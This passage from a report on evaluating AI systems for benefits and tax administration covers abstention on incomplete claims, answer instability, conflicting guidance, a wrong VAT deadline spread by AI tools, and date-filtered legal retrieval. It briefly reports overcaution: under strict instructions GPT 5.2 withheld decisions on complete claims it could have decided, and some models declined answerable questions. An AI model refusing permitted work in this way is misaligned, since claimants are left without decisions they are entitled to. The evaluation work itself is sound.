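The simplest alternative to SPEC is to tell a model firmly not to guess. Afane and colleagues gave three of the models longer instructions to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing, name the missing facts and check every statutory requirement. GPT 5.2's accuracy rose from 30% to 90% on incomplete cases but fell from 85% to 68% on complete ones, because it began to hold back on claims it could have decided. Gemini 3 rose from 15% to 65% on incomplete cases and lost only two points on complete ones. Sonnet 4.5 improved on both but still recognised only 44% of the incomplete cases.

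The best model then depends on how many real claims lack a decisive fact. With strict instructions, Sonnet 4.5 scores 90% on complete claims and 44% on incomplete ones, while GPT 5.2 scores 68% and 90%. In the published results, where 56% of cases are incomplete, GPT 5.2 leads overall by 80% to 64%. If only 20% of claims were incomplete, Sonnet 4.5 would lead by about 81% to 72%. Sonnet 4.5 leads whenever the incomplete share is below about 32%.

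The next table applies the same calculation to three shares of incomplete claims. The middle column is the study's own mix.

| System | 20% incomplete | 56% incomplete | 87% incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, strict instructions | 81% | 64% | 50% |
| Gemini 3, strict instructions | 83% | 75% | 68% |
| GPT 5.2, strict instructions | 72% | 80% | 87% |
| GPT 5.2, plain instructions | 74% | 54% | 37% |
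| SPEC | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Always "inconclusive" | 20% | 56% | 87% |

At 20%, the strict instructions leave GPT 5.2 slightly worse off than the plain ones did.

The 87% in the last column comes from another Colorado study, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026). Eight adjudicators worked through a sample of 200 past claims and chose to seek more facts in 87% of the files they handled. Afane and colleagues cite this figure and suggest that SPEC's advantage over other methods is probably even greater in practice. That holds against systems that decide too readily, but SPEC's lead over GPT 5.2 with strict instructions shrinks from nine points to two, and a program that never decided anything would score as well as GPT 5.2.

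The 87% is also a poor estimate of how many claims in the whole caseload are incomplete. The sample covered only people who had quit, so it left out undisputed layoffs, which need little or no fact-finding. The researchers also chose cases partly by whether the original official had asked for more information. And an adjudicator may ask a question to be thorough, even when the answer makes no legal difference. An agency should estimate its own share by having experienced adjudicators mark a random sample of new claims as complete or incomplete, using only what was on file when each claim arrived.

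Overall accuracy also treats all errors as equally bad. If 200 of 1,000 claims were incomplete, then with strict instructions Sonnet 4.5 would decide 112 of those too early and fail on 80 complete claims. GPT 5.2 would decide only 20 too early but fail on 256 complete claims. If deciding too early does at least twice as much harm as failing on a complete claim, GPT 5.2 is the better choice despite its lower accuracy. The published tables don't divide the failures on complete claims into wrong decisions and needless requests for information. An agency's own test should separate them, because a claimant can usually recover more easily from an unnecessary question than from a wrongful denial.

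### Other ways to trigger abstention

Developers can also use a confidence signal from the model itself, such as the probability it assigns to its answer. The system answers when the signal is above a threshold and otherwise hands the case to an official. Researchers call this selective prediction and measure its coverage, which is the share of cases the system answers, and its selective risk, which is the error rate among those answers. If a system answers 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 40 of them wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%. Raising the threshold normally lowers both coverage and selective risk.

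A model's confidence can be accurate and still fail to reveal that a fact is missing. Suppose 95% of people who ask about the heating allowance have an energy bill. A model with no information about the widow's bill could be 95% confident that she has one, and would be right about most people in her position. But the agency would still have no evidence that she meets the requirement. Afane and colleagues distinguish how confident a model should be given the available information from whether that information is enough to answer at all.

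A system can also answer the same question several times and hand over the case if the answers differ. This can catch unstable answers, but a model may make the same mistake every time, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in all 70 of Simpson and colleagues' repeat trials. Afane and colleagues tested a related method called self-consistency, which looks for a consensus among several lines of reasoning. With GPT 5.2 and the strict instructions, this method recognised 58% of the incomplete cases, compared with 90% for the strict instructions alone. Adding instructions to look for gaps raised the 58% to 84%, but accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 72%.

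Conformal prediction replaces a hand-picked threshold with one calculated from past cases. Suppose an agency has 99 past claims with known outcomes. It gives each a score of one minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct outcome, so a high score means the model thought the correct outcome was unlikely. It takes the 90th smallest score as the cut-off. For a new claim, the system keeps every possible outcome whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If only "eligible" remains, the system can decide. If "eligible" and "ineligible" both remain, or neither does, an official takes over. The outcomes kept will include the correct one at least 90% of the time, on average, provided the new claims come from the same mix as the old ones.

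That guarantee is an average, so, like a good overall accuracy score, it doesn't protect rare cases. It also doesn't apply separately to the claims the system decides alone, where the error rate may be above 10%. It lapses when the law changes, because old outcomes no longer show what the new rule requires. Closed files usually include facts that adjudicators gathered later, so a cut-off based on those files may not suit claims as they first arrive, with those facts missing.

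A system can also check for unfamiliar inputs. It converts each new case into numbers, as a retrieval system does with documents, and flags any case whose numbers are far from those of earlier cases. This could catch the widow's case if she mentions the canal boat and the bottled gas. If she leaves them out, her case looks like any other pensioner's, so the check is unlikely to flag it. The check may also flag an ordinary claim because it is worded unusually. It is most useful alongside a checklist, because it may flag circumstances that the checklist doesn't cover.

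The Colorado comparison did not include conformal prediction or a check for unfamiliar inputs, so it cannot show how either would perform on unemployment claims.

A more capable model will not necessarily abstain more often. Afane and colleagues cite *AbstentionBench* (2025), which found that larger models were no better at abstaining and that further training in reasoning made models worse at it. A model can also detect a gap and answer anyway, so *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) measures detection of a missing condition separately from abstention. SPEC is designed to link the two by blocking the decision when it detects a critical gap.

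Several remedies try to change how models reason. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses training, which an agency that buys a finished model usually can't repeat. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) uses an instruction, which an agency could copy more easily. Under this instruction, the model must not make unstated assumptions, and must stop and answer "I don't know" if its reasoning depends on missing information. That answer is safer for a claimant than a guess, but it doesn't give her a next step.

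An agency should also check which answers a published abstention score counts as abstaining. The grading instructions in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) list "making assumptions" as a form of abstention, so "assuming you have an energy bill, you qualify" could count. A chatbot might reasonably give this answer if it also explained what to do without a bill, but a system that pays claims could not act on it.

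### Turning a gap into a useful question

Once a system has found a gap, somebody has to ask the claimant or employer about it. Afane and colleagues stopped at "inconclusive", so their results don't show whether requests for the missing facts would have led to correct decisions. Evidence from other fields suggests that choosing the right question is difficult. They cite QuestBench, a test of logic and mathematics problems with a missing piece. Models picked the right clarifying question only 40% to 50% of the time, even when they could solve the complete problem. In MediQ, a simulation of medical consultations, prompting models to ask questions reduced their performance by 11% compared with diagnosing immediately.

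Magesh and colleagues tested a tool that helps with this step. It suggested topics to follow up and drafted questions, which adjudicators could edit or delete. The eight adjudicators alternated between weeks with and without the tool, and produced 788 drafts in all. Six reviewers from the department's quality team and senior management compared drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

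All eight adjudicators rated the tool as useful. It saved them an average of four seconds per claim, which could easily be due to chance, and reviewers found no overall improvement in quality. Questionnaires grew from 3.8 to 4.3 questions, but the tool did not lead adjudicators to question more people. Two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and it may have helped them, since reviewers strongly preferred the drafts those two wrote with it. RegLab (2026), the Stanford group behind this research, reports that its Colorado fact-finding pilot won a national award, but the award is not evidence for SPEC, which is separate work.

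In Colorado, fact-finding can take weeks as questions and replies go back and forth. A system that finds one gap, waits for an answer and then finds another would add to the delay. The system should instead ask for all the missing facts that could change the result together, and for no others. Magesh and colleagues also suggest checking for missing information while the person is still filling in the application and can answer immediately.

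A checklist built from the original heating allowance rule would correctly flag the widow's missing energy bill and prompt her for it. She can't provide one, so even a well-timed request would not help, and repeating it would only delay her claim. The form should let her reply that she has no energy account and explain why, and that reply should send her case to an official.

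## Testing for conflicting guidance and inconsistent answers

A claimant can give a chatbot every fact it needs and still get a wrong answer. Suppose a man spends January in hospital and asks on 10 February whether he can still claim the heating allowance. The chatbot tells him that he has missed the deadline of 31 January. A week earlier it told his neighbour that people had until 31 March. Several faults could explain this:

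- The national agency's page gives 31 January and the city council's page gives 31 March.
- The regulations give people who were in hospital until 31 March, but the agency's page mentions only the general deadline.
- Everyone has until 31 March, but an unofficial advice site published the wrong date and the chatbot repeated it.
- The official sources are correct and agree, but the model gives different answers when someone repeats or rewords the question.

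The man can't tell these apart, but the agency has to, because they need separate fixes. The council's page would still be wrong if the agency used a better model, and correcting the page would not make the model's answers consistent.

### Telling the causes apart

The tester needs a copy of the system that shows which passages the search returned and lets her hold them constant. She can then work through five steps:

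1. She asks the identical question 20 times with the same passages. If the answers differ, the model varies from run to run.
2. She rewords the question without changing its facts and keeps the same passages. If the answers differ more than in step 1, the model is sensitive to wording.
3. She turns the live search back on and repeats the rewordings. Differences that appear only now come from the search, which is fetching different pages for different wordings.
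4. She compares the official pages with each other and with the statute and regulations. Some pages may contradict each other. Others may agree but leave out an exception.
5. If no official source contains the wrong answer, she searches the web for it and runs the system with outside sites blocked. An error that survives the block probably comes from the model's training.

One question can have several faults, so she should complete every step. A model's answers in step 1 may also vary because the passages contradict each other. To check this, she repeats the step with a single correct passage.

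| Finding | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers differ with one correct passage | The model varies between runs or wordings | Vote over several runs, or use approved text for that question |
| Official pages give different answers | The sources conflict | Apply an order of authority and have the owner correct the page |
| Official pages agree but the law has an exception | The guidance oversimplifies | Restore the exception, or ask about it before answering |
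| No official source has the answer | An outside site or the model's training | Restrict the sources and publish an explicit correction |

### Asking the same question twenty times

A language model normally chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of 0 the model should always choose the most likely token, so many people expect identical answers when they repeat a question. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested this on 500 cases from the United States federal courts of appeals.

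The researchers chose cases in which one judge had dissented, so that each side had a serious argument. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reduced each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. It also changed the names, because the models had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. The researchers then asked three models which party should win each case, 20 times per model, with identical text and the temperature set to 0. They called a model unstable on a case if even one of its 20 answers named a different winner from the rest.

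| Model | Unstable questions | Share of the 500 | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The makers of these 2024 models have since replaced all of them, so the rates may not hold for any model an agency would buy now. The questions were also much harder than most questions about benefits, so a chatbot should do better on a deadline that a regulation states outright. But 20 runs can miss some variation. If a model gives the less common answer 5% of the time, that answer has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 runs.

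The companies don't disclose enough to show why the answers varied. One possible reason is that computers round numbers as they add them, so a sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions. Another is that identical requests may go to servers with slightly different hardware. Either could change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer could then differ too.

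A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave each argument. An official who approves a chatbot after reading one good answer to each question would miss this inconsistency.

Changing the model also changes which questions get unstable answers. Only 24 questions got unstable answers from all three models, about twice as many as expected by chance, and most of the instability was specific to one model.

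### What a majority vote can repair

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time and "no" the other 10%. If two people ask it that question, the chance that they get different answers is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%.

The agency can reduce this by running the model five times on each question and giving the majority answer. "Yes" then needs at least three votes. If the runs are independent, the probability is

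0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.991

Voting helps much less when the model is close to evenly divided:

| Commoner answer, single run | Commoner answer, vote of five | Two people differ, single run | Two people differ, vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 18% | 2% |
| 80% | 94% | 32% | 11% |
| 60% | 68% | 48% | 43% |

Voting makes the system give its more common answer even more often, whether or not that answer is right. If "yes" is wrong in the first row, the vote raises the error rate from 90% to 99%. Voting also does nothing about a conflict between sources. If all five runs receive only the council's page, they will probably all give the council's date.

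Votes from several different models may not be independent either. The three models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested agreed with each other on 70% to 79% of answers, but with the courts on only about half. The researchers suggest that the summaries may have favoured one side, or that the models were trained on similar material.

The agency could instead answer only when all five runs agree, and hand over the rest. If each run has a 90% chance of giving the more common answer, all five would give the less common one only once in 100,000 tries, but the system would hand over 41% of the people who asked that question. That might be acceptable for a few difficult questions with serious consequences. For a common question, it is cheaper to have an official write the answer once and have the chatbot show that text every time.

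### Changing the wording

People rarely word the same question identically, so a test that repeats identical text covers only part of the problem. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, argue that neither a temperature of 0 nor retrieval guarantees the same answer to questions with the same meaning. Even with the same documents, a model may select or emphasise different parts of them.

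One proposed method is further training that groups differently worded versions of a question and rewards the model for answers that are informative and vary little within the group. This reduced variability in a small model that gave job and investment advice. The result may not carry over to benefits, because the experiments used no retrieval and the versions differed in details such as the person's gender. The reward also depends on a statistical measure of how informative an answer is. In principle, answers giving 31 January and 31 March as the date could score equally well on it.

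An agency can test whether wording changes the system's answers without training a model. For each important question, the tester writes about ten versions, such as one in the language of the official form, one in the words of someone who has never seen the form, one with spelling mistakes and one with a long irrelevant story. She records the legal answer in each reply and ignores differences of style. If eight versions produce the answer 31 January and two produce 31 March, 16 of the 45 possible pairs of answers disagree, or 36%.

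The test set also needs pairs of near-identical questions with different correct answers, such as one that includes "I was in hospital" and one that includes "I was at home". Otherwise a chatbot that gave everyone the same deadline would get a perfect score.

### When retrieved pages disagree

When a RAG system retrieves only one of two conflicting pages, the model has no sign of the conflict. If it retrieves both, the model may choose one date, report the disagreement, or combine the pages into a rule that neither supports, such as 31 January for online claims and 31 March for paper ones. Its choice may depend on legally irrelevant factors, including the order of the passages or how closely one matches the question's wording.

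The agency can measure this by planting conflicts on purpose. Suppose the regulations set 31 January and the council's page is wrong. The tester supplies the passages herself and runs each arrangement 20 times:

| Passages supplied | Correct response | Meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| National page, then council page | 31 January | The model does not apply the order of authority |
| Council page, then national page | 31 January | If it passes the row above, the order of the passages affects the answer |
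| National page and three copies of the council page | 31 January | If it passes both rows above, repetition outweighs authority |
| Two national pages with different dates | No single date, and a handoff | The model hides a conflict it cannot resolve |

The tester should also run the full system and record how often the search retrieves both conflicting pages. Even a model that handles every planted conflict well will miss most real ones if the search usually returns only one of the pages.

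### Setting an order of authority

The statute usually has the most authority, followed by the regulations made under it, the agency's manual, and its web pages. Court decisions on what the statute means also outrank the manual. For example, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, publishes manuals for its staff and for tax professionals. HMRC's *Issue 143 of Agent Update* (2026), a newsletter for tax agents, describes them as HMRC's interpretation of the legislation and the basis for its decisions. A manual is therefore not law, but it is good evidence of how HMRC will treat a taxpayer.

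Always following the higher-ranked source would cause new errors. If the statute sets a general deadline and lets regulations extend it for people in hospital, the two sources don't conflict, and the system must apply both. Rank also depends on which body has power over the question. The system should rank the council's page below national sources for the national allowance, but not for a grant that the council runs. It also needs a separate rule, based on dates, for choosing between old and new versions of the same law.

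Each document needs labels for its rank, the body that issued it, the scheme it covers and the official responsible for it. The software can then exclude the council's page before the model writes an answer about the national allowance. The model may still take its wording from a plain-language web page, as long as someone has checked the page against the regulations.

Conflicts in deadlines, amounts and age limits are the easiest to find. A script can collect these values from every page about a scheme and list the ones that differ. It would catch a deadline given as 31 January on one page and 31 March on another. It would miss conflicts between pages that describe a condition in different words, so someone who knows the scheme has to read those pages.

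Ranking the sources doesn't settle a conflict when both have the same rank or the law itself is unclear. The system should then send the conflict to the policy owner, the official responsible for the rule. A useful report contains the question, both passages, the people likely to be affected and a date for a reply. Tax Adviser's *HMRC Guidance* describes HMRC's work on ways to mark manual pages where an issue is under review, for instance because of a tribunal challenge. A chatbot could treat such a mark as a reason to hand the question over.

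While the owner decides, the chatbot can safely give the earlier date to someone who asks in December. If it gave that date to the man who asks on 10 February, he would think he was too late to claim. It should instead tell him that official pages give different dates, advise him to claim at once, and pass his case to an official.

The owner should then correct the page itself. Adding an instruction to the chatbot instead would leave the error in place for everyone who reads the website or asks another AI system. HMRC received 1,525 comments on its manuals in twelve months, and 60% led to improvements. This suggests readers find many real faults, although HMRC considers the number of comments low given how much the manuals are used.

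Some pages have no owner to receive a report. The British Department for Business and Trade (DBT, 2026) looked for guidance it could unpublish so that AI systems would not repeat it. It searched for pages with no owner, no update in five years and fewer than 11 views in that time. These criteria are cautious, but they miss outdated pages that many people read. A page with few views may also be the only one that explains a rare exception, such as one for people who live on boats, so somebody should check for that before removing it.

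### Guidance that is right for most people

Agencies had trouble with inconsistent answers long before language models. At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, telephone staff used to look up answers in printed publications and sometimes gave callers conflicting replies. In 2008 the IRS gave them a program that led them through fixed questions and supplied an answer to read out. The IRS concluded that their answers became faster, more accurate and more consistent, and in 2010 it announced a public version, the Interactive Tax Assistant. Blank and Osofsky (2023) recount this history in *Automated Agencies*.

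The public tool follows fixed paths, so the same choices lead to the same answer, but Blank and Osofsky found answers that departed from the law. Procedurally Taxing, a tax-law blog, reports that the errors involved common deductions, including work clothes, medical expenses and charitable gifts. The tool oversimplified the rules, asked too few questions and left out legal requirements.

Blank and Osofsky call this practice "simplexity", which means presenting complex or ambiguous law as though it were simple, leaving out exceptions that still apply. *Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025) discusses one of their examples, in which the tool answers that the cost of a home health aide is not deductible as a medical expense, although the person's unusual circumstances arguably justify the deduction. Blank and Osofsky suspect that the IRS chose answers that are correct for most taxpayers and accepted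 errors for the rest.

Another example involves a student with a swimming scholarship. She has to enter how much of the scholarship was payment for services she had to perform. Her award letter requires her to stay eligible for swim meets and adds that she may have to attend fundraising events, so she selects "All". The tool then classifies the scholarship as taxable, which may be wrong. The correct option depends on whether swimming for a college counts as a service, which is a legal issue even though the question looks factual. Testers would miss this problem if they checked only that "All" leads to the programmed answer. They need to give ordinary people the award letter and see which option they choose.

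An answer can also mislead by putting an important qualification last. In a third example, an employee asks whether the cost of a business degree is deductible. The reply suggests that it is, and only then adds that employees can no longer deduct educational expenses. According to HMRC's *Guidance Strategy Forum notes* (2026), tax professionals raised a similar concern about GOV.UK Chat, reporting that it gave a definitive answer before putting it in context, and HMRC agreed to investigate.

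An answer can also be accurate but too narrow. Blank and Osofsky asked Emma, the American immigration service's chatbot, whether permanent residents can leave the country for eight months. Emma replied that trips of less than a year usually don't affect permanent resident status. But an absence of more than six months can interrupt the continuous residence required for citizenship, and that warning was on a page several more clicks away. A tester who looked only for contradictions would pass this answer, so testers should also ask a lawyer what else the person's plan could affect.

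Blank and Osofsky chose these examples to show how the tools fail, so the examples don't measure how often they fail. The research for *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (2025) ran from 2019 to 2023, and agencies may have changed the tools since. The problem also affects people with advisers. Cauble asked 143 professional tax preparers which sources they would consult on a hypothetical question, and 85 named informal IRS guidance or the IRS website.

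The tester can find missing exceptions by comparing the agency's summary with the list of conditions she made from the statute. If omitting a condition could make someone lose money or status, the chatbot should ask about that condition before it answers. For the heating allowance, the question "Were you in hospital in January?" would be enough. This is easier to check in a tool with fixed questions. As Cauble points out, the IRS can foresee every combination of choices in such a tool and the answer to each, which it could not do with generative AI.

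### The wrong VAT deadline

In 2026 British businesses began to miss a tax deadline because some websites and AI tools wrongly told them that if it fell on a weekend, they could file on the next working day. A business must normally submit its return for value added tax (VAT), a sales tax, within one calendar month and seven days of the end of the accounting period. For a period ending on 30 April 2026, the deadline was Sunday 7 June, as ICAEW's *What is the deadline for submitting a VAT return* (2026) explains. A business that waited until Monday 8 June would be late and could face a penalty.

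HMRC noticed more late VAT returns when the deadline fell on a weekend or bank holiday. LITRG's *Clarifying VAT return deadlines* (2026) warned taxpayers on 6 May. HMRC published its own correction on 21 May, confirming that there was no "next working day" concession and that some external websites and search summaries were wrong. The notice did not give the number of late returns, and AI's role is partly an inference. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reported only that AI software "could be" a contributing factor.

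In *UK tax authority plans digital ambassadors to counter AI misinformation*, Rees describes how HMRC traced a wrong VAT deadline, very probably this one, to a single website. Other sites copied it, social media spread it and AI systems picked it up. A system that chose the date found on the most sites would have given the wrong one, because all the copies came from one mistake.

HMRC's own guidance could also have been clearer. Deloitte's *Weekly VAT News* (2026) reports that the Chartered Institute of Taxation, another professional body, recommended that HMRC update it. HMRC also told a user on its online forum that payment had to arrive by the last working day before a weekend deadline, although the Faster Payments bank service can deliver money to HMRC on a Saturday or Sunday. The forum's advice is safe to follow, but a chatbot relying on it might tell a business that paid on Saturday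 that it was late.

Professional bodies helped to spread the correction. ACCA's *VAT return submission deadlines* repeated HMRC's wording almost exactly, so the right rule appeared on another site that AI systems might read. HMRC has since set up "HMRC Verified", an alert system meant to counter false information online and guide language models towards the official advice. It also plans to send officials, called digital ambassadors, to forums such as Reddit to point people to correct information. Its staff have instructions to make new content "LLM ready". HMRC is considering an AI tool that would compare online claims with official advice and draft replies for a person to approve.

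According to HMRC, the changes led language models to highlight the correct information. An independent check would put the weekend question to several public AI systems in different wordings, before and after each correction. It should also test some tax errors that HMRC had not corrected, for comparison, because models and websites change for other reasons too.

Limiting an official chatbot to official pages would keep this kind of error out of the sources it retrieves, but many people will still ask a general AI system or a search engine. For deadlines, a program that calculates the date is more reliable than any of these. HMRC has shown its guidance forum a prototype that lets people add tax deadlines to their calendars.

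## Keeping answers tied to the law that applies on the relevant date

A program that calculates deadlines is reliable only if it uses the rule that applies on the relevant date. Updating the system promptly after an amendment keeps it from applying outdated law to new events. But if the update deletes the old rule, the system makes the opposite error, newer-law bias, and applies the new rule to events the old one still governs.

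Both errors matter to public bodies because much of their work concerns the past. A tax return covers a year that has ended, and a backdated claim covers weeks before the person applied. An appeal may be heard long after the decision it challenges, and often depends on the law that applied at the time.

### One income under two rules

Families in the UK may have to pay back some or all of their Child Benefit through the High Income Child Benefit Charge. The charge depends on the adjusted net income of the higher-earning partner, which is taxable income less items such as pension contributions. The percentage of the benefit that the family pays back is

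(income − L) ÷ X, up to a maximum of 100

L is the income at which the charge starts, and X is the amount of extra income that adds one percentage point. HMRC's policy paper, *The High Income Child Benefit Charge threshold* (2024), announced new values for both from 6 April 2024. GOV.UK's guide to the charge, *High Income Child Benefit Charge*, now gives the old and new figures together. For a parent with an adjusted net income of £58,000, they work out as follows:

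| Tax year | L | X | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | £50,000 | £100 | 80% of the benefit |
| 2024–25 | £60,000 | £200 | Nothing |

A chatbot that applied stale law to 2024–25 would tell this parent to expect a charge of 80%. If she received £1,331.20 for one child, she would expect to repay about £1,065 that she doesn't owe, and might stop the payments to avoid the bill. A chatbot with newer-law bias would tell her that she owes nothing for 2023–24, and the real bill would surprise her. A chatbot could also mix the versions, using the old L with the new X, and get 40%, which is wrong for both years.

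Parents who paid the charge through a tax return had until 31 January 2025 to pay it for 2023–24, almost ten months after the new rule began. Throughout that time, the correct answer to "Do I have to pay the charge?" depended on the tax year, so a chatbot had to ask which year the parent meant.

Even a system that knows when each payment fell due can apply the wrong law if it misses a transitional provision, a special rule for cases that straddle a change. New claims for Child Benefit can be backdated by up to three months. HMRC's *Information on changes to the High Income Child Benefit Charge* (2024) gives the example of a claim made on 6 May 2024 and backdated to 6 February, so about two months of the money relates to the old tax year. A transitional provision subjects the whole payment to the 2024–25 charge only, under which a parent on £58,000 owes nothing. A system that applied the rule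 in force each week would wrongly charge her 80% of the benefit for February and March.

### The Munich study

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested both errors on German law at the Technical University of Munich. They had a language model write questions about real amendments to six statutes, including the civil code and the income tax act. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer then reviewed 697 questions and kept 312:

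- 115 questions depended on an amendment made after the tested models' training data ended.
- 113 questions depended on an older version of one provision.
- 84 questions required several provisions, at least one of them in an older version.

In one question from the first group, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The law required a signed letter until the end of 2024, but an email has been enough since 1 January 2025. In a question from the second group, a police officer orders a blood test from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge. The law has allowed this only since August 2017, so the order was unlawful.

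The models answered questions in four settings. In the first they used only what they had learned in training, and in the second they could search the web. The other two settings used retrieval-augmented generation with a filter that removed every version of the law not in force on the relevant date. One of these retrieved the provisions closest in meaning to the question, and in the other the model chose provisions from the statute's table of contents.

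A separate model, given the reference answer, scored each answer from 0 to 1 on four criteria. The next table covers the questions about recent amendments. It shows the share of answers from ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 that got full marks on three of the criteria. The ranges cover both models and, in the last row, both retrieval methods.

| Setting | Correct outcome | Fully correct reasoning | Right version of the law |
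|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 24–40% | 0% | 5–14% |
| Web search | 47–63% | 3–17% | 17–56% |
| Date-filtered retrieval | 83–87% | 46–51% | 70–75% |

Many of the questions have only two possible answers, so guessing would get about half of those right. The models did worse than that when answering from memory because the questions were designed so that the old rule gives the wrong answer. The models also rarely signalled doubt. Sonnet 3.7 declined to answer 22 of the 115 questions, and ChatGPT-5.1 declined none.

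Even with date-filtered retrieval, only about half the answers had fully correct reasoning. Most of the others were only partly wrong, since the average mark with retrieval was at least 0.78 on every criterion. Faulty reasoning matters more to an official who has to give reasons for a decision than to a claimant who only needs a yes or no.

The questions about older law went to three newer models. These are the shares of correct outcomes on the 113 questions that involved a single provision:

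| Model | Memory | Web search | Date-filtered retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 79%, on questions that required combining several provisions. ChatGPT-5.2 scored 57% to 62%, partly because it declined to answer up to 20 of the 84 questions. An agency may prefer a refusal to a wrong answer, but someone then has to handle those cases.

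Web search was the least consistent remedy across time periods. Models using it scored 0.20 to 0.24 lower on questions about events before October 2014 than on later ones, probably because search engines favour recent pages. The researchers found no significant difference in the other settings. Training can make a model search more carefully. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) describes a legal research agent that ran more than 500 dated searches after training, compared with 97 to 227 for untrained agents. An agency that runs its own search can add the date to every query without training a model.

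A possible weakness is that the model marking the answers may itself be biased towards current law. Prior and colleagues had a legal expert independently mark 192 of the answers and found strong agreement with the model's marks overall, though somewhat less on questions about older law.

### How a date filter works

Before anyone asks a question, the agency has to store every version of each provision with the dates on which it started and stopped applying. The Munich system then worked through these steps:

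1. The software looks for a date in the question by matching patterns such as "February 10, 2025". This becomes the as-of date.
2. It discards every version that was not in force on that date.
3. The language model identifies which statute the question concerns.
4. The search finds the six passages closest in meaning to the question among the versions that remain. In the other variant, the model picks provisions from the table of contents.
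5. The system gives the model the full text of the provisions those passages come from.
6. The model answers from that text.

An ordinary search can't do step 2 because successive versions of a provision are nearly identical. The standard French corporate tax rate fell from 33⅓% in 2018 to 25% in 2022, with a different rate each year, and every version has the same article number. A search by meaning has almost no basis for choosing between them, whereas a program that compares dates can pick the right one.

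When Prior and colleagues removed the filter for a subset of their questions, accuracy fell substantially, but they don't say by how much. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) give figures for French tax law in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*. They asked eleven models 209 questions about rates, thresholds and allowances on past dates. Average accuracy was 3.0% when the models answered from memory, 2.7% when they were given the current text, and 98.3% when they were given the version that applied on the date in question.

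The two low figures mostly result from the study's design. Cymbler and colleagues discarded any question that a model had answered from memory during selection, and the current text contains the answer to only one of the remaining questions. The 98.3% is more informative because it shows that models almost always read the right figure once they have the right version. But every question gave its date, and 84% also named the article. The three researchers work for companies, Talia and Databricks, so an independent repeat would be useful.

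Supplying the right text doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Even with the filter, DeepSeek V3.2 got full marks for applying the right version on fewer than half of the questions about older law. The published results don't separate failures to find the provision from failures to follow it. *BLT* (2023), an early test, isolated the second kind by giving models an amended section of American law and asking for its text. Claude 2.1 returned the original wording in 17 of 1,000 attempts. That model is long out of date, but an agency can easily run the same check by putting an altered amount in a test document and seeing whether the chatbot uses it.

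The filter also depends on step 1. The parent's backdated claim involves two dates, 6 February and 6 May, and a pattern-matching program cannot determine which date is legally relevant.

### Choosing the date that counts

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, studied this choice in court cases. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes on 1 January 2021, but courts still apply the old statutes to many earlier events. For example, a court deciding a dispute in 2023 about a guarantee given in 2016 may have to use the law in force in 2016.

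The researchers collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of them decided under the old statutes and half under the Code. They gave each model the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and asked which provisions applied. Because of the cost, they tested the nine main models on random samples of 100 cases of each kind, repeated four times.

The score for a case is the number of provisions the model named in the right version, divided by the number of provisions that the model named or the court applied. If the court applied two provisions and the model named both, but one in the wrong version, the score is 1/2. If the model also named an irrelevant provision, the score is 1/3.

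All nine models scored between 70% and 84% on cases under the new Code, but only between 1% and 24% on cases under the old statutes. Citing the Code where an older statute applied accounted for between 69% and 94% of each model's errors, weighted by the number of laws in the case. The opposite mistake never accounted for more than 14%.

The models could usually answer direct questions about the law they failed to apply. When shown a provision and asked whether it came from the Code or an older statute, they were right 88% to 100% of the time. They also scored above 80% on 16 questions about which law governs which events. A chatbot could therefore correctly answer an agency's test question, such as "Does the new rule apply to earlier payments?", and still misapply the rule to an actual claimant.

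Better general reasoning did not help much by default. Scores on three standard reasoning tests were almost unrelated to scores on the old-law cases. Huang and colleagues then added one of two hints to the instructions. The weak hint reminded the model to consider when events happened and whether the law applies retroactively, without stating any rule. The strong hint added a short summary of the rules. These are some of the scores on old-law cases:

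| Model and setting | No hint | Weak hint | Strong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B, thinking | 3% | 39% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4, low effort | 8% | 44% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 9% | 39% | 44% |
| GLM-4.7, thinking | 8% | 34% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 1% | 11% | 16% |

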